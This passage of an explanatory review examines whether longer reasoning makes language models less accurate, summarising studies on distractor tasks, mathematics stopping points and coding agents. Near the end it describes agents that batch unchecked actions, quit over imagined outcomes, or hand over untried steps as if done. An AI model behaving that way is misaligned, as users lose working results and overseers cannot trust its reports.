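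To see whether this was typical, the researchers measured the correlation between each feature and the predicted grades. The table shows the results for Opus 4. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls perfectly in step as the other rises. The journal version of Gema and colleagues' paper lists all the correlations.

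| Feature | Correlation with real grades | With predictions, reasoning off | With predictions, shortest budget | With predictions, longest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| High stress | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.27 |

As the budget grew, the predictions depended less on study hours, the best predictor of real grades, and more on sleep, which predicts almost nothing in this data set. The match between predicted and real grades fell from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.20 at the shortest budget and 0.14 at the longest. More than half of that drop came from switching reasoning on, and the rest came from the sixteenfold increase in budget that followed. Sonnet 3.7 is a better example of harm from length itself, because its figure fell almost steadily, from 0.20 to 0.11, 0.08, 0.04 and then about zero.

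It is debatable how far these predictions count as bad reasoning. Outside this data set, it is reasonable to assume that tired and stressed students do worse. The student's five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, as they do in several other records printed in the paper, so "physical activity" probably covers whatever time was left over. A model given no examples cannot know that, or that the most stressed students in this sample had the better grades. In the long traces, the model built an elaborate explanation on common-sense assumptions that happened to be wrong here, and each addition moved the prediction further.

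Adding examples to the prompt largely solved the problem. With sixteen graded students as examples, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and study hours stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 at every reasoning budget, and the match with real grades stayed above 0.6. In their reasoning traces, models looked for the most similar student in the list and slightly adjusted that student's grade. Only o3-mini still got worse as its reasoning got longer.

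A general hint did not work as well. In the journal version, Gema and colleagues added a true sentence saying that study hours, or more vaguely "time investment", are often the strongest predictor. Every model they tested except the two from Alibaba still got worse with longer reasoning, but now for nearly the opposite reason: in their traces, the models focused too much on study hours and neglected everything else.

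Examples can also mislead models. The researchers built an artificial version of the data in which students who study more do better overall but worse within each group. Models that saw examples from one group and predicted grades in another were off by 1.2 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 within the same group. The error stayed flat between 100 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Zebra puzzles

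In a zebra puzzle, the solver has to work out who is where in a row of people from clues such as that the squash player stands immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing. The 200 puzzles tested come from the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard and range from five people with five characteristics each to eight people with eight. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in the largest grid without backtracking takes about 6,400 tokens, well under the 16,000-token limit, so running out of tokens should not explain many failures.

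When the prompt asked for longer reasoning, four of the nine models (the three Claude models and o3-mini) became more accurate, and the other five showed no clear trend. But when the models chose their own reasoning length, all nine were less accurate in their longer answers.

In the short traces, the model usually fixes the positions it can be sure of and works outwards from them. On one puzzle with eight people, the shortest of Claude's five traces took 6,205 tokens and reached the right answer. In the longest traces, the model guesses far more, trying one arrangement after another, running into contradictions and doubting deductions it has already made. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may restrain this guessing. Alternatively, an early mistake may cause both the extra length and the wrong answer.

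The setups lead to different but compatible practical advice. Asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning may help it solve a zebra puzzle, but someone who already has five of its answers to the same puzzle should put the least trust in the one with the longest reasoning.

The wording of the request matters more for these puzzles than it did for the fruit task. As its reasoning budget grew, o3-mini improved when told to use the whole budget but got worse when told it didn't have to. Distracting clues may also affect the results. In the controlled setup, the puzzles on which o3 improved with longer reasoning were those with eight people, the only ones without such clues. But these are also the largest puzzles, so extra reasoning could help most there.

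### How mixed the trends are

Gema and colleagues summarize their results in a grid of nine models, five tasks and two setups. They record a rise or a fall only if accuracy changed by more than two percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For grades, the error had to change by more than 0.05 points. They class smaller changes as flat, and larger changes with overlapping intervals as noisy. The table below counts the models in each class and omits the paradox questions, which are not in the grid.

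| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Controlled: flat or noisy | Natural: worse | Natural: better | Natural: flat or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
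| Total out of 45 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

In the controlled setup, longer reasoning raised accuracy as often as it lowered it, even on tasks the researchers had selected to show harm. Claude models account for eight of the eleven declines.

The natural setup produced 21 declines and no improvements, which looks much worse for long reasoning than the controlled setup's results. But 16 of the 21 declines came from two tasks, the zebra puzzles and the mathematical distractors. On the Python distractors, the natural setup produced fewer declines than the controlled setup.

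The labels also don't show the size of a change, so DeepSeek-R1's fall of 40 points and a fall of three points both count as "worse". For the grades, a change of 0.05 is tiny on a ten-point scale. Qwen3-32B is the only model that predicted grades better with longer reasoning, but its predictions were still negatively correlated with the real grades (−0.17, compared with −0.43 before). The intervals in the controlled setup are probably a little too narrow, because the researchers counted three runs of the same question as three separate questions.

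The paper's text does not always match its grid. The text describes DeepSeek-R1's accuracy as falling sharply on the zebra puzzles in the controlled setup, while the grid labels it noisy. The text also describes Opus 4's accuracy on those puzzles as rising, falling and recovering, while the grid lists only an improvement. The grid is better for counting how many models changed because it applies one rule throughout, but it can't show the shape of a curve.

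### Where longer reasoning did no harm

The researchers also used the controlled setup to run Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including ASDiv and GSM8K, on which Chen and colleagues had measured wasted reasoning. The three models' overthinking on these problems was wasteful, but none of them lost accuracy as the reasoning budget grew.

The fourth set, GSM-IC, is the most informative because it adds irrelevant sentences to ordinary word problems. The researchers kept only the hardest versions, where the added sentence is on the same topic as the problem and uses numbers of a similar size. Even then, accuracy remained stable. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the distractors in GSM-IC being easy, whereas those in their own counting task look harder than the question itself.

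The null result may also be partly due to simple problems giving a model little to write about. Even when told to use every token, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these arithmetic problems, less than they wrote on the counting questions. We therefore can't tell from this result what would happen if a model spent 10,000 tokens on a sum from GSM8K.

The same three models were also tested on nine tasks from the older Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. With longer reasoning, all three models got better at copying a sentence exactly, grammatical mistakes included. On a task that redefines familiar symbols, for instance by setting π equal to 462, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed level. On a logic task, all three scored above 98% at every reasoning length.

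The exception was the task with the altered proverb ("heavy" instead of "fonder"). OpenAI's two models improved, but Sonnet 4 lost accuracy once it reasoned at all, and then lost no more as its traces grew. So tasks that expose weaknesses in bigger models mostly don't expose weaknesses in longer reasoning. A written trace gives the model a chance to revise its immediate answer. This can help with the proverb, where that answer is wrong and the model may notice the instruction as it reasons, but it can hurt on the fruit question, where the immediate answer is right.

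### Beyond artificial tasks and 2025 models

Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic and may therefore underestimate how such failures appear in real use, where interactions are more complex. The tasks could equally overestimate the failures, because real prompts do contain irrelevant material, such as a search result on a related topic, but few contain five false leads written to be tempting.

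The journal version tests whether the stilted wording of the questions causes the failures. Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 new questions in fluent English, each with five plausible distractors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still got worse with larger reasoning budgets, so clumsy wording can't be the whole explanation. The new questions are still not typical, because Sonnet 4.5 was told to sway the reader away from the correct answer. The grades and zebra puzzles are better evidence on ordinary work, and their controlled results were mixed or favoured longer reasoning.

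*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about sound. Accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning in a model with no special training for it, and fluctuated without clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. With a further penalty for overthinking, it reached 77.1%, using traces of only 35 to 40 tokens. This is at most a loose parallel to the Claude experiments, where traces ran to thousands of tokens, but it suggests that the decline depends on how developers train a model.

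The tendency for accuracy to fall as reasoning gets longer could reverse in newer models, as several earlier trends with model size did. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer than the nine that Gema and colleagues tested.

The questions are public, so anyone can rerun them, but the controlled curves for Claude Fable 5.2 would lack their starting point, the runs with reasoning off. A researcher could vary the effort setting instead of a budget, as Gema and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. The natural setup would work unchanged because it needs only repeated answers and a count of reasoning tokens.

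## Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

In mathematics, longer reasoning mostly doesn't cause the errors. Small open models seldom lose a correct answer by continuing to reason, and their long traces are less accurate mainly because runs that go badly take longer. There is stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes errors on questions with tempting distractors, where some models became less accurate when researchers asked them to reason more. Studies of graduate-level science questions and programming report larger losses, but their way of measuring losses inflates the figures.

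### A confused run is both longer and more often wrong

A model that answers the same question twice rarely writes the same trace, because it picks each token partly by chance. In one run it may find a good method at once, while in another it misreads a condition and generates thousands of tokens trying to make sense of the results. The misreading makes the second run both longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer.

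Suppose a model gets confused in one run out of five. Its clear runs take 5,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time, while its confused runs take 15,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. Sorted by length, the long runs look much worse. But if stopping the confused runs at 5,000 tokens would have left them right only 10% of the time, the extra reasoning tripled their accuracy.

Every study that sorts runs by the length the model chose has this problem. Gema and colleagues' natural setup has it too, even though it compares answers to the same question, because those runs still differ in how well the reasoning went.

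Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the reasoning budget themselves. If they assign budgets at random, or run every question at every budget, confused runs should be about equally common at each budget. The confused runs will probably still be among the longest within each budget, but this doesn't bias a comparison of averages across budgets. Gema and colleagues' controlled setup works this way. Some doubt remains because a larger budget may change the whole trace rather than only add to its end.

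Researchers can remove that doubt too by cutting a trace partway through, asking the model for an answer at the cut, and comparing it with the answers the model reaches when it continues from there. Both kinds of answer follow the same reasoning up to the cut, including any confusion in it.

### Shorter answers to the same question are more often right

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) report the largest gap between short and long traces, in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 20 answers to each question from four open models and compared the shortest-trace answer, the longest-trace answer and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

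| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The accuracy gap between the shortest and longest reasoning traces reaches 34.5 points for the Nemotron model. The researchers excluded runs that hit the token limit, so those runs can't explain the gap. Harder questions still took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones, so the advantage of short traces appears only when comparing answers to the same question.

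Hassid and colleagues conclude that longer thinking can degrade results, but their results could also arise if confusion makes a model both reason longer and make mistakes. In all four models, the longest trace is less accurate than a random one by a wider margin than the shortest is more accurate. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the margins are 19 points and 5 points. An unusually long run therefore seems to be a sign that something went wrong, while an unusually short one is only a little better than average. This pattern could also arise if reasoning does more harm as it gets longer.

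The researchers also counted words that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of them in correct mathematics traces and 352 in incorrect ones. Longer traces naturally contain more of these words, but incorrect traces usually had more than correct traces of similar length. This suggests length is partly a sign of an unproductive search.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by training two conventional models on reasoning traces for 1,000 questions. For each question, they used the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 57.9% on the competitions after training on short traces, 56.3% after random ones and 56.0% after long ones. The researchers chose the trace length in this experiment, but a short trace is also likely to be a more direct solution, so the model may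 have learned from better examples rather than merely shorter ones. The 1.9-point difference between short and long traces is also far smaller than the 34.5-point gap.

Very short traces are not always best. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters and ranked them by length. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at the fourth-shortest answer for one model and the second-shortest for the other. On the harder MATH set, it peaked at the second-shortest and the shortest. In three of the four cases, accuracy rose with length and then fell, with the peak close to the short end.

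Su and colleagues compare answers to the same question, which keeps the question and the model constant. They say this holds all other factors constant, but what happens during each run can still vary. The 8,000-token limit may also matter. Incorrect answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of those runs probably reached the limit before the model had settled on an answer.

The researchers then trained the models to prefer shorter answers, whether right or wrong. Answers became considerably shorter, especially the incorrect ones, which accounted for most of the reduction, and the researchers describe the resulting accuracy as acceptable. If excess length had caused many of the errors, we would expect this training to raise accuracy noticeably, though it could also have done damage that hid the gain.

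Whatever causes the correlation between longer reasoning and errors, someone with several answers to the same question can reasonably favour those with shorter reasoning. But the correlation doesn't show that stopping a long run early would have prevented an error.

### The answer now and the answer later

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines two probabilities that a researcher has to measure to show that longer reasoning causes errors. Both apply at any point in a chain, meaning the trace of a single run. The commitment is the probability that the answer would be correct if the model stopped at that point. The verdict is the probability that the answer will be correct if the model continues to the end. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

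Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer if they continue. The answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now would gain 25 percentage points in the first and lose 25 in the second. Many researchers train detectors to predict whether a run will end correctly, but such a detector estimates only the 50% chance that both chains share, so it can't show which one to stop.

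Tracking the verdict over time doesn't help either. Suppose an ideal forecaster reads the trace as the model writes it and gives a 70% chance of a correct final answer. If the forecaster expected to say 60% after the next paragraph, the right forecast would already be 60%. An ideal forecast is therefore a martingale, which means it can rise or fall with new evidence but its expected change is always zero. Because it already includes any damage that further reasoning is likely to do, it can stay level while the model is gradually making a good answer worse.

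The commitment has no such restriction. It can be expected to rise when the model is making progress and to fall when continuing tends to spoil the answer. Zhou and colleagues call the expected change at each step the drift. Write π for the commitment, Φ for the verdict and b for the drift. At the end of the chain, the current answer is the final answer, so π and Φ are equal there. Adding up the expected changes from step t to the end gives:

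πₜ − Φₜ = −E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … ]

E is the expected value given everything the model has written up to step t. If the model has a 75% chance of being correct if it stops now and a 50% chance if it continues, the remaining reasoning will lower its chance of a correct answer by 25 points on average. Continuing can still be worthwhile when one step is harmful, if later steps make up for it. When tokens have a price, continuing is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the expected cost.

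### How accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

A common way to plot the effect of reasoning length is to take all the chains still running at each length, ask each for an answer, and plot the share that is correct. Such a curve can fall without any chain getting worse. Consider four chains on four different problems:

| Chain | Answer if stopped at 1,000 tokens | Situation at 2,000 tokens |
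|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Finished earlier with the right answer |
| B | Right | Finished earlier with the right answer |
| C | Right | Still running, answer still right |
| D | Wrong | Still running, answer still wrong |

At 1,000 tokens, all four chains are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. At 2,000 tokens, only C and D are running, and accuracy among them is 50%. The curve drops 25 points even though no chain has changed its answer. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so those still running tend to be on harder problems.

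Zhou and colleagues split any such drop into two parts. The within-chain change is the change in accuracy from the earlier point to the later one among the chains still running at the later point. For C and D, this is 50% − 50% = 0. The composition effect is those chains' accuracy at the earlier point minus the whole group's accuracy at that point, here 50% − 75% = −25 points. The two parts add up to the total change, but only the within-chain change measures what further reasoning did to the answers.

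### How often models lose a correct answer in mathematics

The main experiments tested two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH500 problems. Both models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each chain of reasoning could run to 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the chain, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued.

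To measure the harm from longer reasoning directly, the researchers took all 379 chains in which the smaller model had a correct answer at or before 2,048 tokens, without looking at how the chains ended. They sampled four new continuations from the first correct checkpoint of each chain. These ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). For 348 of the 379 chains, all four continuations kept the right answer.

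Even this modest figure covers only chains whose current answer is correct, where continuing can only lower accuracy. It leaves out the gains from continuing when the current answer is wrong. A stopping rule would also have to include a test for whether the current answer is correct.

A few problems accounted for much of the loss. Twelve of the 379 original chains had ended wrong, and new continuations from the same points in those chains kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest. In a separate test, the researchers ran eight new chains on each of 367 problems. In 3.4% of these chains, the model had a correct answer by 2,048 tokens but finished with a wrong one. Ten problems produced 40% of these failures, so the loss on those problems recurs across runs.

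The smaller model also usually recovered from a planted mistake. At 90 of the correct points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the trace saying that the model had made an error and giving a wrong number as the answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false hint.

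Zhou and colleagues then split the accuracy curves for six models. The figures below are in percentage points and cover 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, except the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384.

| Model and test | Change in accuracy among running chains | Within-chain change | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
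| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500, longer limit | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The within-chain change was positive in every setting, including three further variations of difficulty and numerical precision, meaning that chains still running gained more correct answers than they lost. The curves fell only because successful chains had finished and dropped out of the sample. The estimate for the longest run is the least certain, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8, but letting the same chains run to 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096 raised overall accuracy from 75.7% to 80.9%.

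Token limits distort comparisons by length in a similar way. When the researchers sorted chains by length, accuracy fell by about nine points for every additional 512 tokens. Most of that drop came from chains that reached the limit without finishing. Among chains that finished, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one.

### The most that perfect stopping could gain

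Zhou and colleagues' oracle is an imaginary decision-maker that knows the right answer, which no real system would. It stops each chain at the first checkpoint where the model has the right answer, or lets the chain run to the end if there is no such checkpoint. No stopping rule that uses the same set of checkpoints can be more accurate.

On chains set aside for testing, the oracle raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. So even perfect stopping would have added only 1.8 and 2.5 points, and its main benefit would have been using 39% fewer tokens.

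These figures rest on very few cases. The test sets contained 110 and 80 chains, and each gain comes from two chains that reached the right answer and then lost it. The 95% intervals run from zero to 4.5 points and from zero to 6.2 points. Checking more often also catches more losses. In a set of 240 chains, the researchers found five when they checked every 512 tokens and seven when they checked every 256. "About two points" is therefore a reasonable summary for these models on MATH500, but not a general upper limit.

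### Why other studies report much larger losses

Two other studies from 2026 also forced models to answer partway through their reasoning traces, but reported far more harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* found that two language-only models reached and then lost the correct answer on 20% to 33% of questions. In models that reason about images, the rate varied widely and was as low as 3.9% in one test. Guan and colleagues found average accuracy losses of 5.64 to 13.40 points, depending on the model. The studies tested different tasks and defined a loss differently.

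| Study | When it asked for an answer | What it counted as a loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, continuations | Every 512 tokens, one answer | New continuations from a correct point end wrong | 3.6 points on MATH500 |
| Zhou and colleagues, oracle | Every 512 tokens, one answer | Final accuracy falls short of the oracle's | 1.8 and 2.5 points on MATH500 |
| Guan and colleagues | About every 256 tokens, 16 answers | Accuracy at the end is below the trace's best point | 1.8 points on MATH500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on LiveCodeBench, 17.0 on GPQA |
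| *Thinking Past the Answer* | Before any reasoning and after every line, one answer | Any correct answer along the way, then a wrong final one | 20–22% of questions on GPQA, 33% on AIME 2025 |

On MATH500, the first two studies in the table nearly agree. Both tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for which Guan and colleagues measured a loss of 2.8 points and Zhou and colleagues measured an oracle gain of 2.5. The high averages come from the other tasks, especially GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems), neither of which Zhou and colleagues tested.

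*Thinking Past the Answer* uses the most generous definition of reaching the correct answer, which is giving it at least once. On GPQA, the traces averaged 126 lines for one model and 177 for the other, and the model had to give an answer after every line. Answers after neighbouring lines are closely related, so they aren't independent guesses, but with four options, even five independent random guesses have a 76% chance of including the right one. The paper could therefore easily count a model as having reached the correct answer and then lost it when the model never knew it.

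The paper argues against this explanation because, in models that reason about images, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though free-form answers are harder to guess. This is evidence against blind guessing, but the two formats contained different questions, and the free-form ones may have been harder and produced longer traces, with more chances to land on the right answer. A model weighing three candidate answers may also name the right one when forced to answer, without having settled on it.

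The results on AIME problems show how much the definition matters. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports losses on a third of the AIME 2025 questions for both its language-only models, one of them a Qwen3. Guan and colleagues tested two other versions of Qwen3 on three years of AIME problems and found losses of 2.5 and 1.5 points. They sampled 16 answers each time they measured accuracy, so one lucky guess counted as a sixteenth of a correct answer rather than a whole one.

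Their own measure is also too high, for two reasons, the first of which is noise. They chose the best point of each trace after seeing the results, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. When they repeated the calculation with only four answers at each point in the trace, the average loss was 11.07 points, compared with 9.87 for eight answers, 9.34 for twelve and 9.03 for all sixteen. These figures follow a smooth curve that would level off at about seven points if extended to an unlimited number of answers, so noise probably accounts for around two of the nine points.

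Hindsight accounts for some of the rest. Suppose a model is torn between two options and, if forced to answer, is right half the time. It then reasons further and settles on the right option in half of its runs and the wrong one in the others. Accuracy is 50% whether it stops early or continues, so the extra reasoning does no harm on average. But comparing each run's final accuracy with its best point shows a 50-point loss in runs that end wrong and none in runs that end right, which averages to a 25-point loss. This is probably common on multiple-choice questions, because even a model that is guessing starts with about a one-in-four chance of being right.

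Guan and colleagues report another result that helps to separate the harm done by longer reasoning from the advantage of choosing stopping points in hindsight. An oracle that uses the results to pick the best stopping point for every trace reaches about 81% accuracy, against 72% at the end of the traces. With a single token limit for all 16 traces of a question, the oracle reaches only about 76%. More than half of the gain therefore depends on adjusting the stopping point to fluctuations in individual runs. Even the remaining four points are an optimistic estimate, since the shared limit is also chosen using the results.

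*Thinking Past the Answer* gives evidence that continuing to reason helps on balance. When the researchers stopped the image models' traces once an answer had stayed the same for five lines, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after only two unchanged lines lowered it to 63.2%. The paper's most dramatic graph shows the chance of still being correct dropping to about 20% some 100 lines after the first correct answer, but this probably also reflects a composition effect. The traces averaged about 17 lines, so very few can have lasted that long, and those few were probably on unusually difficult questions.

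Some of the larger losses may still be real. The 12.4-point loss on LiveCodeBench is the hardest to dismiss, because a program that passes its tests is rarely a lucky guess. Hindsight can still inflate that figure if a model wavers between a working approach and a faulty one. Researchers could measure the real harm by repeating the experiment on programming problems and GPQA, with fresh continuations from starting points chosen without regard to how the traces ended.

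### What this means for the distractor tasks

The composition effect does not explain the falls in accuracy that Gema and colleagues found in their controlled setup. They averaged over all runs at each budget, including those that finished early, so no successful runs dropped out of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the declining curves in earlier research largely reflect which chains remain, but this explanation can apply only to curves that leave out finished chains. A tendency for confused runs to go on longer can't explain the controlled results either, because the researchers set the budgets. The request for more reasoning very probably caused Claude Opus 4's loss of accuracy on the counting questions.

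The natural setup provides much weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because we would expect the same declines if models both reasoned longer and made more mistakes when confused. Neither DeepSeek-R1's sharp drop on the counting questions nor the nine models' declines on the zebra puzzles clearly reappeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

We can't assume that reasoning models lose as few correct answers on distractor questions as they do in mathematics, because their accuracy without reasoning is very different on the two kinds of task. Guan and colleagues' six models solved an average of 13% of the AIME problems without reasoning and 67% with full reasoning. A model that starts out mostly wrong has a lot to gain from continuing. On the fruit question, Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning could hardly improve its accuracy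 but could lower it a lot. The closest thing to a distractor in Zhou and colleagues' study was a set of false hints, and the one model they tested this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, overcame almost all of them. But that model could redo the mathematics and find the mistake, whereas no calculation on the fruit question would show that the percentages are irrelevant.

Model size is probably a smaller obstacle to comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, but Guan and colleagues tested three from the same family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their average losses were 13.4, 9.5 and 8.9 points, so the larger models kept correct answers somewhat better. This is weak evidence about Claude models, which are trained differently and showed most of the declines in the controlled setup.

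None of these studies cut traces on the distractor questions at a point where the model had the correct answer and sampled new continuations from there. Gema and colleagues' example of Opus 4 reaching 2 and then answering 26 suggests that the model does abandon correct answers, but one trace can't show how often this happens. Outsiders could run the experiment on open models such as Qwen3-32B. For the Claude models, Anthropic would probably have to run it, because the method requires access to the raw trace and the ability to resume it from a chosen point.

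## Do agents do worse when they think more between actions?

Agents do worse when they act on guesses they could have checked, but more thinking is usually not the cause. In the best-known study, OpenAI's o1 solved more software problems at high effort than at low effort. In the few published results for 2026 coding agents across effort settings, scores mostly rise up to the second-highest setting. At the highest setting, some agents gain another two or three percentage points, while others stay level or lose slightly.

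### When the model can look instead of think

An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input before the model chooses the next action. A mathematics problem normally contains all the information needed to solve it, so the model can make progress only by reasoning. An agent fixing a bug starts without the contents of most of the files in its input, but it can open them.

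Suppose a test fails and the bug could be in any one of three functions. The agent might reason for 3,000 tokens and raise its chance of picking the right function from 33% to 60%. Or it could use 300 tokens to run a command that prints what each function returns, and know for certain which one is wrong. The long reasoning would be worthwhile only if the agent couldn't run anything.

Actions also take time, and their results fill up the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's records, so thinking longer before taking them is worthwhile. An agent therefore has to weigh more reasoning against both taking the next available action and stopping.

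### Scoring agents for relying on imagination

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in 19 models. Each model tried to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human engineers have confirmed to be solvable. The paper reports 4,018 runs in its abstract and 3,908 in its results.

They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from outside. This is different from reasoning for too long, because an agent can jump to a conclusion about a file in one sentence. The researchers describe three patterns:

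- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent writes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several actions at once, each of which depends on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first worked. If each step works 80% of the time, a batch of five goes to plan only about a third of the time.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because of an outcome it has only imagined. It may give up, or hand over a list of steps it hasn't tried.

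Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each run and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or less meant the agent interacted appropriately with its surroundings, and 8 or more meant it ignored them. The instructions avoided the word "overthinking" so that the judge wouldn't apply its own definition, and the judge wasn't told whether the fix had worked.

Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. Twenty runs is about one per model, too few to show whether the judge was equally reliable for all 19 models. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces, so the judge scored o1 on its actions alone.

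An agent can get a low score even if it works poorly. In the scoring instructions, one example of a 0 is an agent that keeps retrying similar configurations, as long as it waits for each result.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that thinking causes failure

Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, the success rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for each additional point on the scale, and the score accounted for 89% of the variation between models. Among conventional models, the success rate was 15.9 percentage points lower for each additional point.

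These figures compare models that also differ in ability. In the two families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but we would expect smaller models to solve fewer problems however they divided their time between thinking and acting. The researchers also suggest that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failed actions. If so, failure partly causes the high scores, just as confusion can lengthen a model's reasoning on a math problem.

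The judge may also have detected signs of failure directly. It wasn't given the final result, but it had access to the error messages along the way, and an agent that quits without a working fix has almost certainly failed.

Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the scale, about 1.6 times the conventional models' average of 2.2, although the paper's introduction calls it nearly three times higher. But some reasoning models scored about the same as conventional ones, so training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't have to make it neglect feedback. DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched V3, DeepSeek's conventional model, and QwQ-32B scored 2.28 against 2.31 for the conventional Qwen2.5-32B.

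### What happened when o1 thought more

The most useful comparison for judging the effect of reasoning length is between runs of o1 at different effort settings, because the model stays the same. The table also includes two cheaper strategies, in which o1 attempted each problem several times at low effort and the researchers kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

| How o1 worked | Problems solved | Cost |
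|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two attempts, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three attempts, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

High reasoning effort raised o1's success rate by 8.1 points. The model also overthought slightly less by the study's own definition, as its average overthinking score fell from 2.77 to 2.43. (Cuadron and colleagues write that the low-effort score was 35% higher, but by these averages it was 14% higher.)

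The lower score can't explain most of the improvement. Even if the correlation across reasoning models were entirely causal, a drop of 0.35 points would predict a gain of less than three percentage points. More reasoning probably helped o1 in ways the score doesn't measure, such as finding better fixes.

Using the score to choose between two low-effort attempts gave almost the same success rate as one high-effort attempt and cost 43% less. Picking one of the two at random would have succeeded about 21% of the time, so the score helps identify the better attempt. But as with Hassid and colleagues' short traces, this doesn't show that changing how an agent thinks would have made a failed attempt succeed.

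The savings are also less certain than they look. Two attempts at $400 each come to $800, which leaves nothing for the judge, although it has to read every attempt in full. Even if all 500 problems were used, each success rate would have a standard error of about two points, so the results for two attempts, three attempts and high effort are too close to rank.

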